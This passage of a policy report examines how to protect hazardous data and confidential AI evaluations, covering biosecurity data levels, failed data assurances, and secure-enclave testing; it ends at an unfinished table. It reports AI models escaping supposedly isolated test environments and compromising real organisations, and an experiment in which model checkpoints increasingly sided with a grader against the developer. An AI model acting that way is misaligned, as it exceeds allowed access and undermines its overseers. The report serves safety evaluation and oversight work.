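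The law may require some of these checks. According to Lawfare, US export controls exempt certain published information, but a company's confidential test results generally don't qualify. Even an informal discussion with a foreign national about how a model could help make a biological weapon may need government permission. A holder may therefore need to know the nationality of each person who will see the test. The first page of the WMDP-Bio form doesn't cover nationality.

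### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for newly created data about pathogens, so that each holder does not have to set its own conditions. The more a type of data might help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, the higher its level and the stricter the controls. The levels apply to training data rather than tests, but they are the most detailed scheme covered here for matching checks on applicants to the hazard of the data.

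| Level | Data | Check on the applicant | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None; monitoring is optional | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, such as genetic sequences and protein structures | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores, and a record of the user's intent |
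| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics, such as which hosts they infect and how long they survive outside them | Accreditation of identity | As above, plus hardware security keys, watermarks, and alerts that work across institutions |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use | As above, inside a trusted research environment, plus secure enclaves, decoy data, and checks on how the user types and moves the mouse |
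| BDL-4 | Variants of potentially pandemic human viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance | As above, plus facial recognition, records of where data came from, and misuse detection trained across institutions |

A developer that wanted new measurements of how a human virus evades immunity would normally be requesting BDL-3 data. Someone would have to confirm its identity and approve its project, and its staff would have to work inside the controlled environment. Bloomfield and colleagues also want such environments to bar the export of raw weights for models trained on high-hazard data. A company that planned to sell the finished model might then have no reason to apply.

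Several of the controls could reveal a broken promise. A watermark could trace a leaked dataset to its source, an alert could flag someone who downloads a lot of data the week before leaving their job, and a decoy file could expose an intruder who opens it. But some of these tools aren't ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are hard to preserve when people edit the data, that checks on typing need months of observation for each user, and that hiding sensitive data throughout a research project may be impossible. Approving a purpose also has limits. Marshall and colleagues warn that verifying someone's identity doesn't verify their intent, and that approved users can share their credentials.

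Holders already use simpler versions of this approach. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) note that the influenza database GISAID requires users to provide an institutional email address and accept its terms. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA order screening. For biological AI tools, Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels, with full open release only at the lowest. They would relax the checks on users who access a tool through an API, since the developer can monitor them.

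### Arguments over restricting pathogen data

The main argument for restriction is that nobody can recall data from the open web. Some developers leave virus data out of their models' training, but if the data are public, anyone with a copy of the model can train it on them later. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that computing power and code are widely available, while biological data take money and expertise to produce. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, said that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

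One objection is that much of the data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and cover only new data in their proposal. This answers the objection well if, as they assume, the most dangerous abilities depend on new laboratory measurements of what viruses do, but poorly if models can learn the same things from genetic sequences already online. The researchers acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses replicate and spread from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise widely from such data. They call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect on a model's abilities.

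The restrictions could also slow research when it is most urgent. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) broadly supports the proposal but points out that much early research on the virus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak, but in January nobody knew how significant this one would be. A safer rule might release the data automatically when a new human disease appears and require a panel to act to restrict them again.

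To limit the burden on ordinary research, the BDL proposal would leave most data at BDL-0 and have Congress fund a shared research environment that small laboratories can afford. It would also guarantee deadlines and a right of appeal, because NIH's data access committees can take months and scientists have complained that some of their decisions seem arbitrary.

Bloomfield and colleagues would have an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, because NIH funds much of the research it would otherwise be judging. The rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants. But the scientist leading each project would make the first classification, and an institutional or regional committee would normally review it, though Bloomfield and colleagues argue that institutional committees are often not objective enough about research at their own institutions.

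The definitions are also still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet they define their own levels by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They want the Board to replace this wording with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, two laboratories could assign the same data to different levels, and a developer could apply to the laboratory with weaker checks.

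## Cases in which accepted assurances did not protect the data

An AI developer that promises not to train on a hazardous test, or an evaluator that promises to encrypt its laptops, can fail to protect the data controller's data even if it made the promise honestly. The cases below are sorted into five groups by cause, because the cause determines which check would have helped.

| Cause | Case | The assurance | Who relied on it |
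|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Cambridge Analytica, 2015 to 2018 | The company had received only personality scores from Facebook data, and had deleted them | Facebook |
| True statement about the wrong system | UK Biobank's cloud platform, 2026 | Vetted researchers could not download the files that UK Biobank supplied | UK Biobank and its participants |
| Statement that went out of date | UK Biobank's earlier downloads, from 2012 | Institutions would keep the data secure and delete them after the project | UK Biobank |
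| Sincere but untested belief | Irregular's test environments, 2026 | The environments had no internet access | AI developers, and Irregular itself |
| Promise that nobody could enforce after release | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Approved applicants would use the model only for non-commercial research | Meta |

Some failures have more than one cause. For instance, MORSE's score of 104 was far too high, and it stayed in the government's database for months after a consultant had contradicted it.

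### False statements

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic in the UK, created a Facebook app for his research. He had to accept Facebook's platform policy, which barred developers from selling users' data. The SEC (2019), the US securities regulator, alleged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, then paid to recruit about 270,000 people to install the app and take a personality test. According to the complaint, the app also collected data on their friends, and Kogan gave Cambridge Analytica data about roughly 30 million Americans. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations.

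The Guardian reported the arrangement on December 11, 2015. Within days, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirmed to Facebook that he had transferred personality scores. Facebook told both of them to delete the scores and told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica replied that it had deleted what it received.

In June 2016 Kogan signed a certification that he had deleted all the data. In the same document, he disclosed that he had also given Cambridge Analytica the underlying data, including names, birthdays, locations and page likes. The account Facebook had received in December was therefore false. In April 2017 Cambridge Analytica signed a similar certification, in which it admitted receiving the underlying data and stated that it had deleted them. Facebook thus accepted certificates of deletion from two parties that had already misled it about the same data.

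On March 16, 2018, Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica and said it had received reports that some of the data still existed. The Guardian published its investigation the next day. It is harder to show that the certificates were false than to show that the December account was false. The ICO (2020), the UK's data protection regulator, could not always tell whether the data it found came from Kogan's app, and it required the holders it contacted to certify deletion again. In 2019 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced settlements that required Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, to delete or destroy any personal information they had collected. Kogan had certified three years earlier that he had already done so, but the order doesn't prove that he still had any.

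An inspection of Cambridge Analytica's servers in December 2015 would probably have found the underlying data. Facebook also had reason to suspect the company before accepting the second certificate. Facebook's political advertising staff had asked for it to be investigated in September 2015, and in late 2016 some of them knew that Cambridge Analytica was naming Facebook advertising audiences after personality traits. Cambridge Analytica could have derived those traits from other data, but the names were still a good reason to ask for more evidence than a signed certificate.

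An inspector can find a file on a server but can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. In the autumn of 2014, according to the SEC, Kogan also gave another company the page likes of about 30 million people. Even an accurate certificate from Cambridge Analytica would not have covered that copy.

Delve, a start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates quickly. A former client, writing anonymously as deepdelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the start-up invented evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used certifiers that approved reports without real testing. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that hundreds of companies may be relying on such reports if the allegations are accurate.

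Delve denies the allegations. It says that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, and that what the client called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Many companies start their security policies from a template, so that last claim is plausible. The dispute depends mainly on what the auditors tested. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations as of early December 2026.

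LiteLLM makes software that connects applications to AI models. Its chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would repeat its SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification with another provider and look for independent auditors. Shortly before the announcement, LiteLLM had suffered a breach, which it traced to compromised outside software, according to TechInformed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which works with OpenAI and Anthropic, had confirmed that the attack on LiteLLM led to a breach of its own.

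A rigorous SOC 2 examination would have covered how LiteLLM managed its suppliers, but it could still have missed a component that attackers tampered with after the examination ended. These events therefore don't show that a worthless certificate caused a leak.

A customer that wants to know whether anyone tested a supplier's controls can contact the audit firm directly, ask who did the work and request an example of the evidence. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, adds that a customer should be curious when dozens of companies all report zero incidents. It says fabricated reports are probably unusual, but that there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

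### True statements about the wrong system

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. Research institutions sign a material transfer agreement that forbids them to pass the data on, and UK Biobank vets and trains the researchers it registers. Since August 2024 nearly all new projects have had to use its cloud platform, which blocks downloads of the files that UK Biobank supplies.

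On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank's staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers, according to an investigation by a committee of the charity's board (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered consulting or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, with names and other direct identifiers removed. One of those three listings advertised records on all 500,000 participants.

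The download block covered the files that UK Biobank had supplied, but researchers could still export their own results. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered participants' records and exported them as results. No one at UK Biobank was checking whether exported results contained individual records.

The vetting covered registered researchers, but other people apparently used their accounts. At one hospital, according to its lead researcher, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project used a colleague's login. At another, a temporary employee reportedly did the same. Both explanations favor the approved teams by blaming someone outside them, and UK Biobank could not verify either.

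The remaining listing is still unexplained. It included a screenshot with participant codes that UK Biobank had given to one hospital's project, but a dataset that the first hospital obtained from the seller matched a different hospital's project. UK Biobank could trace the data to a project by comparing them with its records of what it had supplied, so the codes worked much like a canary string that differs for each recipient.

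A check on outgoing files could have caught the exports, and UK Biobank was already planning one. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that family doctors' records would not go on the platform until the check existed. UK Biobank continued to offer the rest of its data without the check. Checking every file by hand would have taken more than 80 full-time staff, and UK Biobank did not expect an automated system until early 2027.

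After the listings came to light, UK Biobank suspended everyone's access until it could check exports, at least by hand, and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Many had presumably kept every promise they made, and some now risked missing deadlines for theses and funded projects.

With help from the British and Chinese governments, UK Biobank got Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, to remove the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but a contractor working for it obtained an extract from one seller, so that seller was evidently able to deliver. Removing a listing also doesn't delete the seller's copy. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in which anyone has re-identified a participant without the participant's cooperation. The National Data Guardian, an official who speaks for patients on the use of health data, still described the data as confidential and was "profoundly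 concerned".

UK Biobank had controls for finding its data on public websites, but none flagged the listings. An independent expert who reviewed the case concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email.

### Promises that went out of date

Before 2024, UK Biobank usually let researchers download its data to their own computers. When it designed this system in 2012, today's secure platforms were not available, and it judged that vetting, contracts and removing identifiers offered enough protection. In agreements that normally lasted three years, each institution promised to keep the data secure and to delete them when the project ended.

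UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before it changed the policy. About 700 have not confirmed that they deleted theirs, although their agreements have expired and UK Biobank has sent reminders. They are still required to delete the data, but an old agreement is poor evidence of how an institution protects the data now. A university might have given a true assurance when it signed, kept the files on a well-run server for three years, then retired the server and lost the only two people who knew where the backups were.

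A missing confirmation doesn't prove that data have leaked, since many of these institutions may have deleted the files without reporting it. But some leaks happened only because records had been downloaded from the platform. Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers have accidentally posted participants' records along with it on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

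UK Biobank published the figure of 700 in its investigation of the sale listings. It could have found the problem earlier by asking for evidence of deletion before each agreement expired and inspecting a sample of institutions. The agreement already allowed such audits, and the investigation now recommends them, focused on the highest risks. Roughly 1,200 projects still had until April 2027 to finish using their downloaded data and confirm its deletion.

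For now, UK Biobank still depends on what recipients tell it. One of the hospitals in the sale cases had downloaded data in earlier years. UK Biobank told the lead researcher to delete everything and received confirmation of the deletion, much as Facebook had from Kogan.

A certification can expire too. Cambridge Analytica had joined the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield, a scheme in which companies certified that they would protect personal data transferred from Europe. The FTC found that the company engaged in deceptive practices relating to its participation, which it kept claiming after letting its certification lapse in 2018. Anyone could have caught this by looking up the company in the scheme's public list.

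An AI developer can avoid most of this problem by setting the deletion date for the week the evaluator's report is due, when the people who know where the copies are will probably still work for the evaluator.

### A belief that nobody had tested

In the summer of 2026, three AI developers disclosed that their models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and compromised the systems of real organisations. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names them as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All three had been working with Irregular, which builds and runs such tests.

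Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, when the machines were in fact connected. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection. OpenAI (2026) gives a similar account of its own tests, in which the models were also told they had no internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional.

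Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the environment was isolated, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone lied. The models' instructions also stated, falsely, that the environment was isolated, and the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. A security questionnaire would not have helped, because Irregular would have answered it sincerely and Anthropic would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

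The accounts are less clear about how the misunderstanding arose. Irregular traces the public disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The Record noted that Irregular did not say how many incidents had occurred in total. Irregular also says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans to document each test's settings and assumptions with its customers. Someone may have misconfigured the machines, or the companies may have understood their agreement differently.

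Anthropic found its incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. The search relied on an incorrect belief about which runs could have reached the internet. In August Anthropic discovered more runs with internet access that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January 2026.

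The simplest check would have been to try to reach an outside website from the test machine before each run and make sure that the attempt failed. This test finds an open connection even if the model never tries to use it. Anthropic lists validation of every route to the internet, along with live monitoring, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Catching the fault through monitoring alone would have been harder. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of suspicious activity, even when nothing has gone wrong.

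The check has to be thorough, and it has to be repeated because settings change between runs. Irregular checked whether the fictional company in one scenario shared its name with a real one, but it missed a little-known website. It now intends to check names again before every run.

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but, according to OpenAI, had not told them explicitly what they could and could not use it for. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems got out through a flaw nobody knew about, which a connection test might not have revealed.

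A commentary in SC Media argues that customers need evidence about the test environment, because a contract that describes it as isolated doesn't make it so. It suggests keeping a dated record of every run, including the software version and the network rules in force, so that an evaluator that later discovers a fault could work out which customers' tests were affected. It also recommends that contracts require the evaluator to notify all of those customers, even if it found the fault during somebody else's test. Otherwise an AI developer may go on trusting results from an environment that its competitor already knows was faulty.

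### A promise that nobody could enforce

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. Researchers at universities, companies and other organisations could apply for the weights. Meta decided each application separately, and those it approved had to accept a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, a link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent.

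The public link exposed the leak immediately. It's unclear who was responsible, and almost all the approved researchers may have kept their promises. With many recipients, however, even a small risk from each one adds up. If each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *p* of leaking the data, then

*P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For example, if *p* is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent with 1,000 recipients but only 1.2 percent with 12. An AI developer with a dozen evaluators is therefore much less likely to have a leak than Meta was, even if it vets them no better, but a single leak would do just as much harm.

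Meta asked some websites to remove copies of the weights, but BitTorrent has no central server from which anyone could delete them. Meta could have sued the person responsible if it had known who that was, but suing would not have got the weights back. UK Biobank had more leverage over the Chinese hospitals because it could at least ban them from a platform they still wanted to use, whereas Meta had already given its applicants everything they had asked for.

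No check on the applications could have reliably prevented the leak, since a researcher with an impeccable record can change her mind or lose a laptop. A different hidden mark in each copy might have helped Meta identify the source afterwards. To keep the weights from spreading at all, Meta would have had to keep them on its own servers. Meta may not have minded the leak much, because in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. A developer that intended to keep its model secret could not have recovered so easily.

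### Why these cases give no failure rate

Outsiders revealed most of these cases: a newspaper, an anonymous researcher, a disgruntled client, and whoever posted the link to LLaMA. Anthropic found its own incidents, but only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. Failures that nobody outside noticed are missing from this list, and there is no good way to estimate their number.

UK Biobank, for example, approved several thousand projects and later found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records. The total would be about six if half of such listings come to light, and about 300 if only one in a hundred does. NIH's list of violations also leaves out any that went undetected. Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 is a rate, but it measures how often models caused an incident in its simulations, not how often a company is wrong when it describes an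 environment as isolated.

Successes are even harder to count. If an evaluator signs an attestation, fixes its login system to make the statement true, and deletes the checkpoints on time, no journalist or regulator has reason to write about it. The developer may not know that the attestation helped either, because it sees only the absence of a leak, which could also be luck.

The cases don't show which cause is most common. Data offered for sale on a public website eventually attract attention, whereas a forgotten copy on an old university server may not. Promises that have gone out of date are therefore probably more common than the few known examples suggest.

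## Technical controls that need less trust in the recipient

UK Biobank still has to ask roughly 700 institutions whether they deleted its data, because each of them received a copy. A data controller doesn't need applicants to promise deletion if it never gives them a copy. It can keep the data in a trusted research environment, where applicants send their analyses, or use a secure enclave, which hides the data even from the people who run the computer. Both controls replace some of an applicant's promises with restrictions, but someone still has to build the restrictions and decide what they let through.

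### From login to checked output in OpenSAFELY

Researchers on UK Biobank's platform work with participants' records, and some apparently disguised those records as results and exported them. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on family doctors' records in England, never shows its users a real record.

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether diabetes made people more likely to die of COVID-19. She must first pass a Safe Researcher course (OpenSAFELY patient leaflet, 2025), and NHS England must also approve her and her project (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY in brief*, 2025). After she logs in, she writes her program using randomly generated dummy data. She can use these data to find errors such as a misspelt variable, but not to answer her question about diabetes.

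She submits the finished program through a website. It runs on the real records in a "Secure Zone" within the domain of the organisations that already hold them, and produces tables and graphs. She can view these in Airlock, a tool also inside the Secure Zone, and request the release of the ones she needs. OpenSAFELY's output checkers then make sure nothing in them could identify a patient and that they fit the approved project. A table showing a single death from a rare disease in a small town would probably fail. Approved results move to a server outside the Secure Zone, where she can collect them. Many outputs never leave the Secure Zone, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), and the platform records each request for changes and her response.

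A licensed download would depend on the researcher's promises to store the records safely, not to look up her neighbours and to delete everything afterwards. In OpenSAFELY she has no records to store, browse or delete. The output check only partly replaces her promise to publish nothing but statistics, because a malicious researcher could write a program that hides a patient's diagnosis in the last digits of an average, and a checker might not notice.

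Companies can use the same approach for AI systems. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project at the video platform Dailymotion that used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Outside researchers received mock data and wrote code to test whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of such videos. They avoided a long legal review because they never saw the real data.

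But Dailymotion saw the researchers' questions before answering them, which would spoil a test of dangerous knowledge that has to stay secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods for outside evaluation do particularly little to protect the evaluator's secrets. An enclave can protect the secrets of both the evaluator and the party being evaluated.

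### Remote attestation step by step

An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that owns the computer could not read this data even by removing the memory chips.

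Suppose an evaluator wants to run hazardous questions on an AI developer's model without letting the developer see them. The steps below combine the accounts in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

1. Measurement. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software, from the firmware to the test program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys, a public one (*pk*) and a secret one (*sk*).
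2. Signature. The hardware signs a report that contains the hashes, *pk* and a random number chosen by the evaluator.
3. Verification. The evaluator checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the report contains its random number, and that every hash matches the value it expects. It can calculate the expected values by building the software from public source code, or ask someone it trusts to do so.
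4. Release of the key. The evaluator uses *pk* to create an encryption key *k* and a locked copy of it, *c*. It encrypts the questions with *k* and sends them to the enclave together with *c*.

The enclave can now recover the key and decrypt the questions:

*(k, c) = Encapsulate(pk)*, and *Decapsulate(sk, c) = k*

Nobody else has *sk*, so nobody else can open *c*. The random number stops the developer from reusing an old report. Because the signed report contains *pk*, the developer can't show the evaluator a genuine report and then substitute its own key. The developer follows the same steps before it sends the model's weights.

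The evaluator no longer depends on the developer's promise not to log the questions, because it can read the program and see that the program has no way of sending them out. When the enclave shuts down, the temporary memory key disappears, which takes the place of a certificate of deletion.

This assumes each side can read all the code, but the developer's code for running the model may itself be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send anything over a network. Software checks the hidden code against the list, so the evaluator can approve it without reading it.

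### The trials of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, OpenMined tested an enclave evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The test put no secrets at risk because it used public substitutes. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, GPT-2, an old model, replaced one of Anthropic's, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential questions.

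A researcher wrote the test program using fake versions of the model and questions. Anthropic and the institute each reviewed and signed the program, and the enclave received the real model and questions over encrypted channels. It then sent the results to the researcher and shut down. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave. None of these times includes setting up the servers beforehand. The trial still exposed the evaluation code to Anthropic and the model's architecture to the researcher.

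Two trials in 2026 used real confidential material. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, into an enclave on its own cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The AI benchmarking group MLCommons held these prompts in a reserve set that no model had previously processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned only about the method.

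The method could also let SecureBio reuse its private holdout questions, because they would no longer appear in a developer's logs.

The trial fell short of the design, however. An enclave normally protects its users from the cloud company, which would need the chip maker's help to get round it. In this trial, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to put considerable trust in the company it was hiding its prompts from. Some of Gemini's code was also still secret and not limited to approved functions, because replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Another evaluator might insist on a different company's cloud, but Google would then have to send its weights there.

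All the organisations that produced the technical report took part in the trials, and they openly acknowledged these gaps. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. OpenMined's 2024 report had reached much the same conclusion.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), while the largest models need many. In 2025, Beers and Toner wrote that scaling up would take significant engineering but that the basic research was done. OpenMined was more cautious in its own report, warning that the timing of messages between processors in a large cluster could reveal how a model works and calling for research on the problem. Google and its partners have said clusters are their next step.

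A neutral host can avoid some of this complexity. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests volunteered models on data their developers haven't seen, in what ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) calls a "sequestered environment". Participants have to trust NIST to keep the test data from the developers. The programme's first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet replace a private test of dangerous abilities.

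### What an enclave costs to run

Schnabl and colleagues measured the overhead of running a model in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The enclave couldn't use a GPU and had limited memory, so they compressed the model. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

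| Set-up | Price per hour | Speed (tokens per second) | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was only about 10 percent slower than the same number of cores without one, but it cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. The lack of a GPU mattered far more. The paper's headline figure is that ordinary cores outside an enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 ÷ $0.12).

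These are still small sums. An evaluation that produced a million tokens would cost $58 in the enclave and $1.20 on the GPU. The delay would be a bigger problem, since the enclave would take more than six days and the GPU less than an hour and a half.

GPU enclaves have since removed most of this penalty. Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, which makes the chips, put the overhead in the Gemini trial at less than 5 percent. At that rate, the lawyers and engineers who review the code would cost far more than the computing.

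Attestable Audits also addresses a weakness of ordinary evaluations, in which a developer could submit one model for testing and sell another. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes it in a public log. Customers who later use the model through an enclave can check that its hash matches. If the developer tested a compressed version, a further statement proves that it came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the trial, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge.

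### What remains to be trusted

The first party that must be trusted is the chip maker, because it vouches for every signature. If its certification keys leaked, a thief could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave. Outsiders also can't inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter them to target one victim.

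Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on enclaves from different makers, so that readers can choose which result to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. If each enclave has an independent 2 percent chance of being compromised, adding a second enclave lowers the chance that every result is unreliable from 2 percent to 0.04 percent, but raises the chance that someone can read the data from 2 percent to almost 4 percent. An evaluator with a secret test should therefore probably use only one enclave.

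Physical access to the machine also matters. Memory encryption is supposed to protect data from someone who opens the case, but researchers have repeatedly published hardware weaknesses in enclaves. The attestation report shows which firmware version the chip is running, so a data controller can refuse to send data to a chip that lacks the latest fixes. The controller should still ask where the machine is and who can get to it.

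The measured code may have faults that a matching hash does not reveal. WhatsApp uses enclaves to summarise private messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. The security firm Trail of Bits examined this system and found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). A small evaluator probably lacks the staff for such a review and would have to rely on the developer's word or an outside auditor.

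Someone must also decide what information may leave the secure environment. In OpenSAFELY, an output checker decides, and the job requires access to the aggregated study files, according to OpenSAFELY's *Data access policy*. In an enclave, the person who approves the program decides, and a thief with that person's password could approve a harmful program. Even an approved program's results can reveal sensitive information. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users might reconstruct part of a model by sending it enough prompts.

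Technical controls cannot erase what people remember. OpenSAFELY limits what researchers can remember by showing them only totals. A person evaluating an AI model who reads its raw reasoning, as some of the assessors embedded at OpenAI do, may remember a training method for years. A confidentiality agreement is still the main protection in that case.

### The tests a closed environment rules out

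Evaluators object that a closed environment can rule out the tests they most need. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list many tests that require more than sending prompts and reading replies. An evaluator might change the activity inside a model to see which parts produce a dangerous answer, trace a hidden trigger planted during training, or retrain the model and compare its safety before and after. Evaluators often improvise this work, choosing the next test after seeing an odd result. If the developer must approve every new program, even half-hour waits soon add up, and the developer learns what the evaluator suspects.

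The developer also chooses what goes into the environment. Apollo Research has asked for access to checkpoints from the middle of training, because a model may behave badly at that stage and learn to hide it later. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with the system that graded it, against the developer's wishes, 40 percent of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87 percent of the time. An evaluator who received only the late checkpoint would not have seen this increase.

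Developers answer that the usual alternative is worse for one side or the other. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that previously either evaluators had to hand over their prompts or developers had to hand over their weights. They maintain that contracts and a no-logging policy have long protected outsiders' prompts, and they present the enclave as an additional safeguard. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to keep a test secret. A closed environment lets an evaluator without those weights do more than it otherwise could.

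Enclaves can allow deeper tests. In the 2024 trial, researchers could write any Python program, as long as both organisations approved it. The main limit is the developer's veto. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the owner of a system could refuse any question. They argue that companies can no longer treat privacy and security as conclusive reasons for refusing, and that the law may have to require access for important research. Their argument goes somewhat too far for the largest models, since nobody has yet reported a successful trial on one, but it is fair when a company refuses an enclave test of a small model.

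For improvised work, a room of developer-controlled machines with a limit on exports may be a better compromise. Apollo proposes this for raw reasoning, and Tlaie and Farrell recommend limits on network traffic. The protection depends on the size of what someone wants to steal:

*days needed = size of the file ÷ daily export limit*

Daily export limits protect model weights well, but they barely protect small secrets unless someone also reads what leaves. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying out a one-terabyte checkpoint would take 1,000 days. The same limit would let through more than 100 million words of text every day, easily enough for useful transcripts, a written description of the training method, or many copies of a hazardous 300-question test.

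### Comparing the five assurances

The costs and times below are rough. They come from different fields, and some come from companies with something to sell.

| Assurance | What it establishes | Cost | Time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
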